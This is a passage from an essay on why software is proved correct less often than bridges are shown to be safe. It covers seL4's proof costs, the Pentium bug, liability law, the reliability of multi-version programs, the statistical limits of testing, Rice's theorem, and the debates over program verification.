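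Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools that other projects can reuse. Even without the tools, proving the kernel took five times as much work as writing it. Klein et al. (2014) put the cost of the whole project at $362 per line of code. They expect that a team repeating the exercise on a new kernel would need 8 person-years in all, twice the 4 that a standard formula predicts for ordinary software of that size. This comparison somewhat understates the extra work of proof, because the seL4 team wrote its kernel in only 2.2 person-years, and 8 is nearly four times that.

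Proof compares better on cost with other ways of reaching high assurance. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels, and certification at the sixth costs $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb. (The 2009 paper gave the figure as $10,000, a typing error that Klein et al. later corrected.) Proof therefore saved money for the few customers who would otherwise have paid for certification at that level, but it was an added expense for other customers.

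The first proof is not the last expense, because a change to the code can invalidate parts of it. Klein et al. describe four kinds of change:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
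| Single-use "reply capabilities" | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The change in the last row added a new kind of capability, a token that gives a program the right to use something. The kernel had strict rules for creating and deleting capabilities, but the new kind had to be created and deleted in the middle of other operations, which broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. As a result, changing less than 5% of the code took 17% as much effort as the original proof. But because of the proof, the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. The team found 144 defects in the C code during the proof, after student projects and work on a version for another processor had found only 16.

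Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, a specification ten times as large would need a hundred times the work, and seL4's 11 person-years would become 1,100. Dividing the system into ten independent modules could in theory cut this to 110, but real modules depend on one another and need extra specifications where they meet. Heiser, who helped create seL4, thinks the expense is justified only for software that many people will reuse. All these figures come from proofs that people wrote largely by hand, before AI systems were used for this work.

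There does not seem to be a sound comparable figure for bridges. As a rule of thumb, engineering design is around a tenth of construction cost, and that includes drawings and site surveys as well as calculation and checking. In any case, the two percentages would measure different things. A bridge's budget consists mostly of steel, concrete and labour, so even thorough calculation adds little to it. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so design and programming make up nearly the whole budget, and extra checking adds proportionally more to it.

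### What failures cost

Bernardi and colleagues argue that the cost of failures justifies the cost of proof. They quote an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022. That estimate should be treated with caution, because it is about 6% of the country's output that year, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the cost of bugs at 0.6% of output in 2002. The total also includes many losses that proving a program correct would not have prevented. The trading firm Knight Capital had a loss of this kind in 2012, when it lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers.

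Engineers at Amazon used a model of one data-copying protocol to find a bug that took 35 steps to appear, and finding it early saved about two months on a four-month project. In *On Software Infrastructure*, Peisert (2023) observes that Amazon and Microsoft both describe formal verification as good business but have not published the financial details. He calls for a large public study of costs and benefits. Without such a study, the claim that proof would pay for itself more widely rests mainly on success stories, and companies have little reason to publicise projects where it did not.

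### Cheap repair, and the test case of computer chips

A software company can send a correction to every customer overnight. The owner of a weak bridge has to close it, restrict its traffic or strengthen it, at great expense. It can therefore make sense for the company to release a program, wait for customers to report faults and then fix them, which Peisert calls "patch and pray".

Hoare (1996) argues in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that supplier and customer are both better off leaving very rare errors alone. Suppose that a large, mature system reveals a hundred new errors a year, each expected to recur only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about half a million such errors. Correcting a hundred a year would take a thousand years to remove a fifth of them, even if no correction introduced a new error.

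Computer chips can help test whether repair costs matter. A chip's logic is as discrete as a program's, so if discreteness kept people from proving software correct, it should keep them from proving chips correct too. But a manufacturer cannot rewrite circuits already etched into silicon, so if repair costs matter, chip makers should use proof more than software companies do.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that his computer was getting some divisions wrong. Its processor, Intel's new Pentium, used a lookup table for division, and five of the entries it used held 0 instead of 2. Most divisions never reached those entries, but those that did could be wrong as early as the fifth significant digit. For example, the chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

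Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. Hoare's reasoning implies that a software company could have left such an error alone. IBM disputed the estimate and stopped selling computers with the chip, and customers were angry. In December 1994, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked. It set aside $475 million for this.

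Chip makers then invested heavily in proof. Intel's rival AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved correct with the proof assistant ACL2. Intel built up its own verification teams, and by 2009 its engineers reported that formal verification had replaced much of the usual testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations.

This is the best evidence for the economic explanation, because chip makers applied more proof to the same kind of logic once mistakes became expensive. But researchers were already developing automatic methods for checking circuits before 1994, so the Pentium bug was not the only cause. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees what the result of a division should be. Chip makers still rely on simulation and testing for much of the rest of a processor.

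### Licences, codes and liability

The law regulates bridge design more strictly than software. In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to sign and seal the plans of a public bridge, and can lose the licence for negligent work. Public authorities also require designers to follow a design code, and major bridges often need an independent check. Anyone may write and sell software. The organisation that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Software vendors commonly license their programs "as is" and limit what a customer can claim to the price paid.

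Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who co-founded the company Praxis, has long argued that suppliers should be liable for defects in their software. Hoare gives an economic reason, which is that error rates across industry have fallen dramatically when those who made the errors had to pay for them. Peisert puts more hope in profit than in legal penalties. He doubts that software will get an equivalent of the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law under which a builder could be put to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner.

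The burden of proof can also fall on the people a faulty system harms, as it did in the Horizon scandal. More than 900 people who ran British Post Office branches faced criminal prosecution because the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Bernardi and colleagues count 700 convictions. The supplier's staff had known of serious defects since around 2000, but the courts presumed that the computer was working properly, so in practice the accused had to show that it was not.

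European law is now moving some of the risk to suppliers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable, without proof of negligence, when a defect injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. Contract terms cannot remove this liability. However, the directive excludes purely financial losses and property used only for work, so it would not have covered most of the damage from the CrowdStrike update.

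The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital components. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. They will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Neither law requires formal proof, and the Cyber Resilience Act makes the existing habit of patching a legal duty.

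### Where the rules recognise proof

Some industries have rules that mention formal methods, but these usually allow or recommend proof rather than require it. In aviation, a 2011 supplement called DO-333 explains how a manufacturer can use formal analysis in place of some of the tests that regulators expect. Airbus was already doing this under the older rules, replacing the testing of individual routines with what it calls unit proof for some safety-critical programs on the A380 and A400M. Bernardi and colleagues cite industry surveys that put typical savings at 30–50%, but Airbus has published no figures. Dassault reported a more modest gain of about one person-month per release from using formal analysis on flight-control software.

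The highest level of the Common Criteria, EAL7, requires a formal model of the design but not a formal proof that the code matches the model, so Klein et al. regard seL4's assurance as higher than EAL7's. In 2021 the electronics company Thales obtained an EAL7 certificate for software that runs applications on smart cards, after proving security properties of more than 7,000 lines of C. The proof involved over 52,000 separate conditions.

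Railway signalling has taken formal verification furthest. Paris metro line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and its builders developed the safety-critical software using the B method. Engineers using this method first write an abstract specification, such as a rule that two trains must never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result directly into code, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. On line 14 this produced about 86,000 lines of code in the language Ada. There were roughly 28,000 conditions to prove. People had to guide the proof of about one in twelve, and software proved the rest automatically. The developers reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved code.

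A signalling system developed with the B method now runs on more than 100 metro lines. The European railway standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 began to replace in 2023, recommends formal methods for the most critical functions. One European project forecast that the benefits of formal methods in signalling would be five times their costs.

In both aviation and railways, companies used proof before the rules formally recognized it. The law encouraged proof mainly by requiring expensive evidence of safety, which proof was sometimes the cheapest way to supply. A general duty to show that software is safe might therefore lead to more proof, but only where proof costs less than testing and documentation, and might otherwise lead to more of those instead.

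### How software became reliable without proof

The most awkward evidence for this view came from Hoare himself. In the 1970s he and others had expected unreliable components to limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, almost none of it proved. By Hoare's account, an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributed only ten or so of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors. The predicted catastrophe had not happened, although MacKenzie's figure looks too low. Bernardi and colleagues list 28 soldiers killed in 1991 after a rounding error in a Patriot missile battery's clock kept it from intercepting a missile, and six patients killed by faulty radiation machines in the 1980s.

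Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the methods of other engineers. Experienced colleagues reviewed designs before anyone wrote code. Companies used tests to judge how well their programmers worked, as a factory tests a few products to check its production line. Customers found most of the remaining errors quickly, because people use even a very flexible program in a few habitual ways.

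Programmers also built in spare capacity by checking for conditions that should never arise and by writing separate programs that searched a system's records for implausible entries and reset them. In one system, such programs lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare compared this with the safety factors of civil engineers, who he said try to make a beam at least twice as strong as necessary. That is a larger margin than the partial factors in modern codes. But he warned that the method is better suited to a telephone exchange, which can drop an occasional call, than to air traffic control, where losing an aircraft is unacceptable.

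Proof contributed indirectly. Programmers stopped letting programs jump freely from one line to another, partly because of theoretical work on how to reason about programs. Compilers also began to check types, confirming, for instance, that a program never uses text where it needs a number. This guarantees a small property of every program that passes, without the programmer having to write a proof.

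Hoare's answer supports the claim that economics explains the gap, but it weakens the usual accompanying complaint that doing without proof is negligent. If reviews, tests and repairs make most software reliable enough at a lower price, doing without proof is often sensible. MacKenzie called the success of unproved software the "Hoare paradox" and, as Gleirscher and colleagues recount, wondered how long it would last as systems became more complex.

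Security is a clearer exception than complexity. The argument for leaving rare errors alone depends on people coming across them by chance, but attackers look for them. The US National Security Agency knew of one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to infect more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Many owners had still not installed the fix.

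## The view that software differs in kind from structures

Between 1985 and 1988, three computer scientists argued that cost, custom and law do not fully explain why software is less well verified than bridges, and that cheaper proofs would therefore not be enough to close the gap. In their view, engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave because steel and concrete respond smoothly to loads and because most bridges resemble earlier ones. They argued that programs need not respond smoothly to changes, and that most of the design in a new program is new.

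### Small changes with large effects

David Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years when he joined a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why he thought nobody could make the system's software trustworthy.

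He began with the difference between continuous and discrete systems. In a continuous system, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who keeps every component within its normal operating range can rule out surprises with ordinary calculus. In the 10 m beam calculated earlier, for example, 1% more load always produces 1% more bending moment. A discrete system jumps from one state to another, and an engineer cannot use calculus to predict the state after a jump.

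Edsger Dijkstra's talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) illustrated the same difference with everyday objects. A violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune. Someone choosing a hammer tries it on the smallest and largest nails and trusts it for the sizes in between. Testing works well for such things because each test also gives information about similar cases. In a program, Dijkstra said, changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences.

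On the processors in most personal computers, the short form of the instruction "jump if equal" has the code 116 and "jump if not equal" has the code 117. In binary, the two codes differ by one bit. Changing that bit in a program that checks passwords could make it reject the correct password and accept any other.

Dijkstra also claimed that no meaningful measure could make small changes in computing have only small effects. When someone challenged this, Dijkstra replied with a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). Suppose changing one bit never moves the stored value by more than 1. Any pattern of n bits can be turned into any other by changing at most n bits, so no two values can be more than n apart. This means 32 bits could hold at most 33 different whole numbers, such as 0 to 32. Computers use 32 bits to hold about 4.3 billion different numbers, so changing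 some bits must move the value far more than changing others.

The proof is correct for whole numbers, but it concerns changes to stored bits, whereas users normally change a program's inputs. Many programs respond smoothly to changes in their inputs. If every number in a list changes by at most 0.01, so does every number in the sorted list. In 2010, Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman published a method for proving automatically that a program is continuous in this sense.

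The behaviour of structures can also change suddenly. A steel ruler 300 mm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick could carry nearly 9,000 newtons along its length before the steel yielded, if it stayed straight. But by the standard formula for a strut that is free to turn at its ends, it buckles at about 46 newtons, the weight of less than 5 kg. The ruler is almost straight just below that load and bows out sideways just above it. Thin cylinders are worse, because dents too small to notice can cut their buckling load to less than half the theoretical value.

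An engineer dealing with buckling is still in a better position than most programmers. The ruler has one important threshold, a formula gives its approximate value, and every smaller load is safe, so a safety margin works. Parnas allowed for systems of this kind, which he called hybrid. Engineers can list the few operating states of such a system and use calculus within each one. A program may have a threshold wherever it chooses between two actions, and 30 independent choices give more than a billion combinations. Software therefore differs from structures mainly in how many jumps it has and how hard they are to locate. Continuity alone does not guarantee that a margin will work, since a continuous function can be very steep. For example, a tiny change to an image can change a neural network's answer.

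### The number of states

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten 32-bit numbers occupy 320 bits, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Parnas pointed out that discrete machines built before computers had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer hardware has a huge number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software also has a huge number of states but lacks this repetition.

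The number of states a program can have rules out exhaustive testing but not proof, as the beam calculation and the proof of binary search both show. A proof needs some regularity that lets one argument cover many states, and programmers can provide it by dividing a program into modules. Ten modules with 100 states each have 1,000 states to check if engineers can examine them separately, but 10²⁰ combinations if any module can affect any other.

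Parnas recommended such modules. He knew many researchers expected logic to do for software what calculus does for structures, but he reported that this had not yet worked. The proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines, and the formulas were often harder to understand than the programs. The seL4 proof later covered a program many times that size, so his 1985 assessment of proof no longer holds for small systems. The mathematical difference between continuous and discrete systems remains, as he said it would.

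### New designs and repeated parts

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a different reason in *No Silver Bullet* (1987). He argued that software is more complex for its size than perhaps anything else people make, because no two parts are alike. A bridge may have 40 identical beams, but a programmer who needs the same operation 40 times writes it once, as a subroutine, and has the program call it 40 times. Making a bridge longer often means adding more of the same parts, while making a program larger means adding different ones.

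This explains why a thousand lines of code are harder to check than their length suggests, but it does not show that a program is harder to check than a structure with a comparably complicated job. An engineer can verify one of 40 identical beams and apply the result to the rest, and a verifier can likewise check a subroutine once and apply the result wherever it is called.

The argument is stronger for whole products. A town that wants a bridge like its neighbour's has to build another one, and an engineer repeats a familiar calculation for the new site, whereas a company can buy a copy of its neighbour's program. Programmers therefore spend most of their time on programs that do not yet exist. Brooks adds that successful software keeps changing because people find new uses for it and keep it after the machines it was written for have gone. Owners also want changes to buildings, but the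 cost discourages them. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017) includes a dialogue about programming errors in which one student objects that building software is not repeatable in the way that building bridges is, because the requirements are always changing.

Novelty also makes past success less informative. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a development method that had met its reliability target in all n previous uses. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92%, far too low for an aircraft's controls. Even that figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

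Programmers now build most applications largely from shared libraries, so software has more standard parts than it did in the 1980s. Engineers designing a bridge with a record span also face problems that experience with earlier bridges doesn't cover. The contrast between software and structures is therefore partly one between routine and novel design, with novel design making up a larger share of software work.

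Brooks also doubted that simplified models could help. He argued that physicists can ignore many details because those details do not affect the result, whereas in software the details are essential. This is too pessimistic, since a static analysis that tracks only the range of each variable, for example, can still prove that certain sums never overflow. But Brooks is right that no such simplification captures everything the program is meant to do.

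### Whether software can have a safety factor

Engineers make a beam stronger than the calculation requires and expect the extra strength to cover small errors in the model. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this depends on continuity and on an identifiable stress, such as load, whose increase brings the structure closer to failure. Software normally has neither, and it usually fails because of a particular combination of events. Adding material does not protect against a wrong instruction.

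A few quantities in software behave like loads. If a control program must finish a calculation every 10 milliseconds, its designers can choose a processor that never needs more than 5, and provide more memory than the program should use. These are safety factors, but they protect only against running out of time or memory. Hoare's programs that searched for and reset implausible records provided a different kind of protection. So does the programming language Erlang, which telephone companies have used for systems that must run for years. Petricek describes its "let it crash" approach, in which a supervising process restarts any part that fails. Restarting works well when an unusual coincidence of timing caused the failure, but it achieves little if the same input arrives again and causes the same crash.

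The closest equivalent to a spare beam is N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. Two versions are enough where the system can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red if the results differed.

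The calculation depends on independence, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

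Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 127 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. About half of the 45 faults involved mistakes that more than one student had made. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers.

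Redundancy still helped. One can calculate from the published counts that an average version failed on 702 cases in a million, and that at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37. Three versions were therefore about 19 times as reliable as one, but they would have been more than 600 times as reliable if their failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the students had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, but Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) reports that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the study's conclusion.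 A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that multiple versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one.

Versions can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together on one input in a million. Instead they fail together on one in 10,000, because the failures of both fall within the same 1% of inputs.

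N-version programming used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The lower cost does not make the versions' failures independent, and models trained on much the same text may well share more mistakes than 27 students did.

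### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Safety rules for civil aircraft limit critical systems to 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This limit is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

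e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹, t is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule, with a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence, which raises the time to about 525,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the 340,000 years to 34, but Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) observes that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

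Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because testers tend to find the frequent faults early and the rare ones late. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that still failed on about one input in 1,300 after six repairs. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

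Systems that act rarely are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that the necessary testing takes 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, compared with more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may act only a few times in its life, so engineers measure its failures per demand. Under Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, the system must handle 30,000 simulated demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

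Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, agree that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. These tests are then limited by how far engineers can trust the simulation and the program that judges the results. The test inputs must also match those in service. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

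Engineers can calculate how likely a bridge is to fail because failure depends in a known way on a few measured quantities. The Eurocode's annual target for the most important bridges is equivalent to about 10⁻¹¹ failures per hour. The calculation leaves out design mistakes, which are the only kind of fault a program has, because code does not rust or wear out. Testing could not show that the rate of serious mistakes in bridge design is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, because that would take about 340,000 years without a failure, at 95% confidence.

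A proof avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate a rate. Littlewood and Strigini say it is evidence for a "probability of perfection", meaning the probability that a program has no faults. If engineers are 99% sure that a program has none, they can be at least 99% sure that it won't fail through a fault of its own, however long it runs. The remaining 1% covers errors in the proof and its assumptions. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false.

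### Rice's theorem

Proof can replace this testing only if someone can find the proof. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states the exact limit on automatic tools mentioned earlier. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

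The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A tool that could always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input would contradict this result. For any program Q and input x, one can write a program R that ignores its own input, runs Q on x and then returns 0. R returns 0 for every input if Q stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. The tool could therefore be used on R to decide whether Q stops on x. A similar construction works for every other property that the theorem covers.

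Rice's theorem still allows people to prove a particular program correct and to build both proof checkers and tools that are sound but incomplete. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could decide any such question by following the program until it stops or repeats a state. With 2 × 10⁹⁶ states this is hopeless in practice, so the number of states is often a more serious obstacle than the theorem.

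Short programs can be hard to analyse. A few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if they find one. Proving that this program never stops means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. But engineers do not need to write a car's brake software in this way.

### Programs designed to be proved

Structural engineers do not have a method for analysing every possible arrangement of steel either. They choose beams, arches and trusses partly because they know how to analyse them, and they reject designs they cannot verify. Physical systems can even be undecidable, though bridge designers have no reason to build one that is. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a single moving particle whose path can simulate any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about where it will go.

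Programmers can be equally selective. *Design for Validation*, a paper prompted by the arrival of airliners that depend on computers to fly, proposes designing a system from the start so that engineers can rigorously validate it. One of its rules excludes designs whose reliability depends directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend planning at the design stage for both proof and statistical testing.

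In practice this means giving up some freedom. Programmers can set a fixed limit on how often each loop repeats, avoid requesting new memory while the program runs, and keep modules from changing one another's data. SPARK, a version of the language Ada, leaves out or limits features that make proof difficult. Linux similarly restricts the small programs that users load into its kernel. A checker rejects any program that it cannot confirm will finish and use memory safely. It sometimes rejects a harmless program, which the programmer then has to rewrite in a form that the checker can verify.

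This reply largely answers the objections from Rice's theorem and from the number of states, since both are most serious for programs not designed with proof in mind. It helps less with the large amount of existing software, which programmers would have to rewrite. It also does not help when nobody can say what the program must do. Parnas thought this alone would make a proof of the missile defence software meaningless, because its designers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like until the attack began.

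## The view that bridges are not proved safe either

Some computer scientists and philosophers deny that engineers prove their bridges safe, as complaints about unproved software usually assume. They point out that an engineer's calculation is about a model of the bridge, and that confidence in the real bridge also depends on safety margins, tests, inspections and lessons from earlier collapses. If they are right, programmers who want to imitate bridge builders should worry less about proof and more about these other practices.

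### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, wrote that there is "no way to deduce logically that bridges stand". They added that if engineers had to demonstrate a bridge's perfection before building it, no bridges would be built, and so none would fall. They also thought that people trust the equations for stress partly because they see bridges that stand.

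Their main argument was about how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If other mathematicians find the result interesting, they restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and in doing so they find mistakes. A published proof can still be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. American and Japanese topologists once published contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's.

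De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs would never go through this process because they were too long and dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof that nobody would read. They also thought real specifications were too irregular to formalise neatly, citing the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. Meanwhile, people did useful work without proofs. For example, the reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which reorders the equations in finite element calculations, was popular for years before anyone could show why it was better than the original version.

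Many of the readers whose letters appear in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) agreed. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful. He worried more about programs that meet their specifications but not their users' needs. In a survey he cited, 69 organisations spent only 17% of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and debugging, compared with 40% on improvements for users.

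The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed, and wrote that a "general election" should not decide whether a theorem is correct. He noticed that the same issue of the journal contained its rules for publishing programs, which covered indentation and comments but did not ask authors to show that their programs worked. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he wrote that De Millo and colleagues had offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a naive idea of verification. He admitted that the naive idea had quite a few supporters.

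CompCert and seL4 are real systems with machine-checked proofs, which disproves De Millo and colleagues' prediction that no verifier would ever accept a complex real-life program. A proof checker confirms each step of the seL4 proof, so nobody has to read all of it, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. Lipton (2019) looks back on the controversy in *A Polemical Overreach?* and asks who proves that the specification is correct. A proof checker can't do this, and review by other people remains one of the main ways to find mistakes in a specification.

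The 1979 paper also warned of a "Titanic effect". When designers believe they have proved a structure correct, they tend to remove the redundancy they had built in to allow for what they did not know, so any failure is a disaster. This warning applies to bridges at least as well as to programs.

### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of the system's software would probably not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of the specification, and a program that met the specification could still have raised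 the alarm.

Smith's explanation is that designers always work from a model, which leaves out most of the world. Traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal, for example, often miss bicycles. The program and its specification both use the terms of the model, and a proof shows only that the two agree. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same limitation, because programmers build them from the same kind of model.

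Even a simple specification can fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, with a specification that requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the author rules out 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14.

The argument also applies to structures. Smith describes a hospital whose beams hold perfectly but with an operating-room door too narrow for a bed. A structural engineer could have checked every beam without noticing the narrow door.

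Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that leaving things out does not always introduce error. The number five describes a bowl of five oranges exactly, whereas a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel only resembles the aircraft. A proof that a chip does arithmetic correctly can likewise be exact, provided the physical chip behaves as its designers specified. Ladkin adds that a specification can include human behaviour as a condition, for example by stating what an aircraft's systems will do if the pilots follow their procedures.

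This reply is stronger for software than for bridges, because engineers know the strength of steel and the force of the wind only approximately. It also does not cover cases where designers overlook something, as they did at Thule. Smith's objection remains influential, and Andrew Dickson has since applied it to AI. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, who writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

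### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes a physical machine to do something. People can prove facts about the algorithm, but they can learn how the machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. No proof can therefore guarantee what a program will do when it runs. By the same reasoning, no proof can guarantee that a bridge will stand.

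Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare's claim, in a 1969 paper on program proof, that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by pure deduction. The mathematician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence in his article on the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), but left out the words "in any given environment", as a reader pointed out. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection to Hoare's claim works only on the first reading.

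Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal that had published it (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They said that verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees, and that Fetzer had ignored their work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that those are physical systems too, so any conclusion about how they behave still depends on experience.

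Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a very short refutation of the claim that verification is always impossible. If a specification is so weak that every possible behaviour satisfies it, then any program provably meets it, so verification is possible. The argument is valid, but nobody would learn anything useful about a program from such a proof.

Fetzer and his critics were closer than their language suggests. In a later online discussion, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and his critics claimed little more than that. They still disagreed about how much confidence applied mathematics can justify. Structures offer some evidence on that question, because engineers have long relied on calculation and investigated many of the failures.

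### Tacoma Narrows: an effect missing from the model

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November, in a wind of about 19 metres per second (42 mph). Its main span was 853 m long, but the girders that stiffened its deck were only 2.4 m deep, about 1/350 of the span. The ratio for the Golden Gate Bridge is about 1/170.

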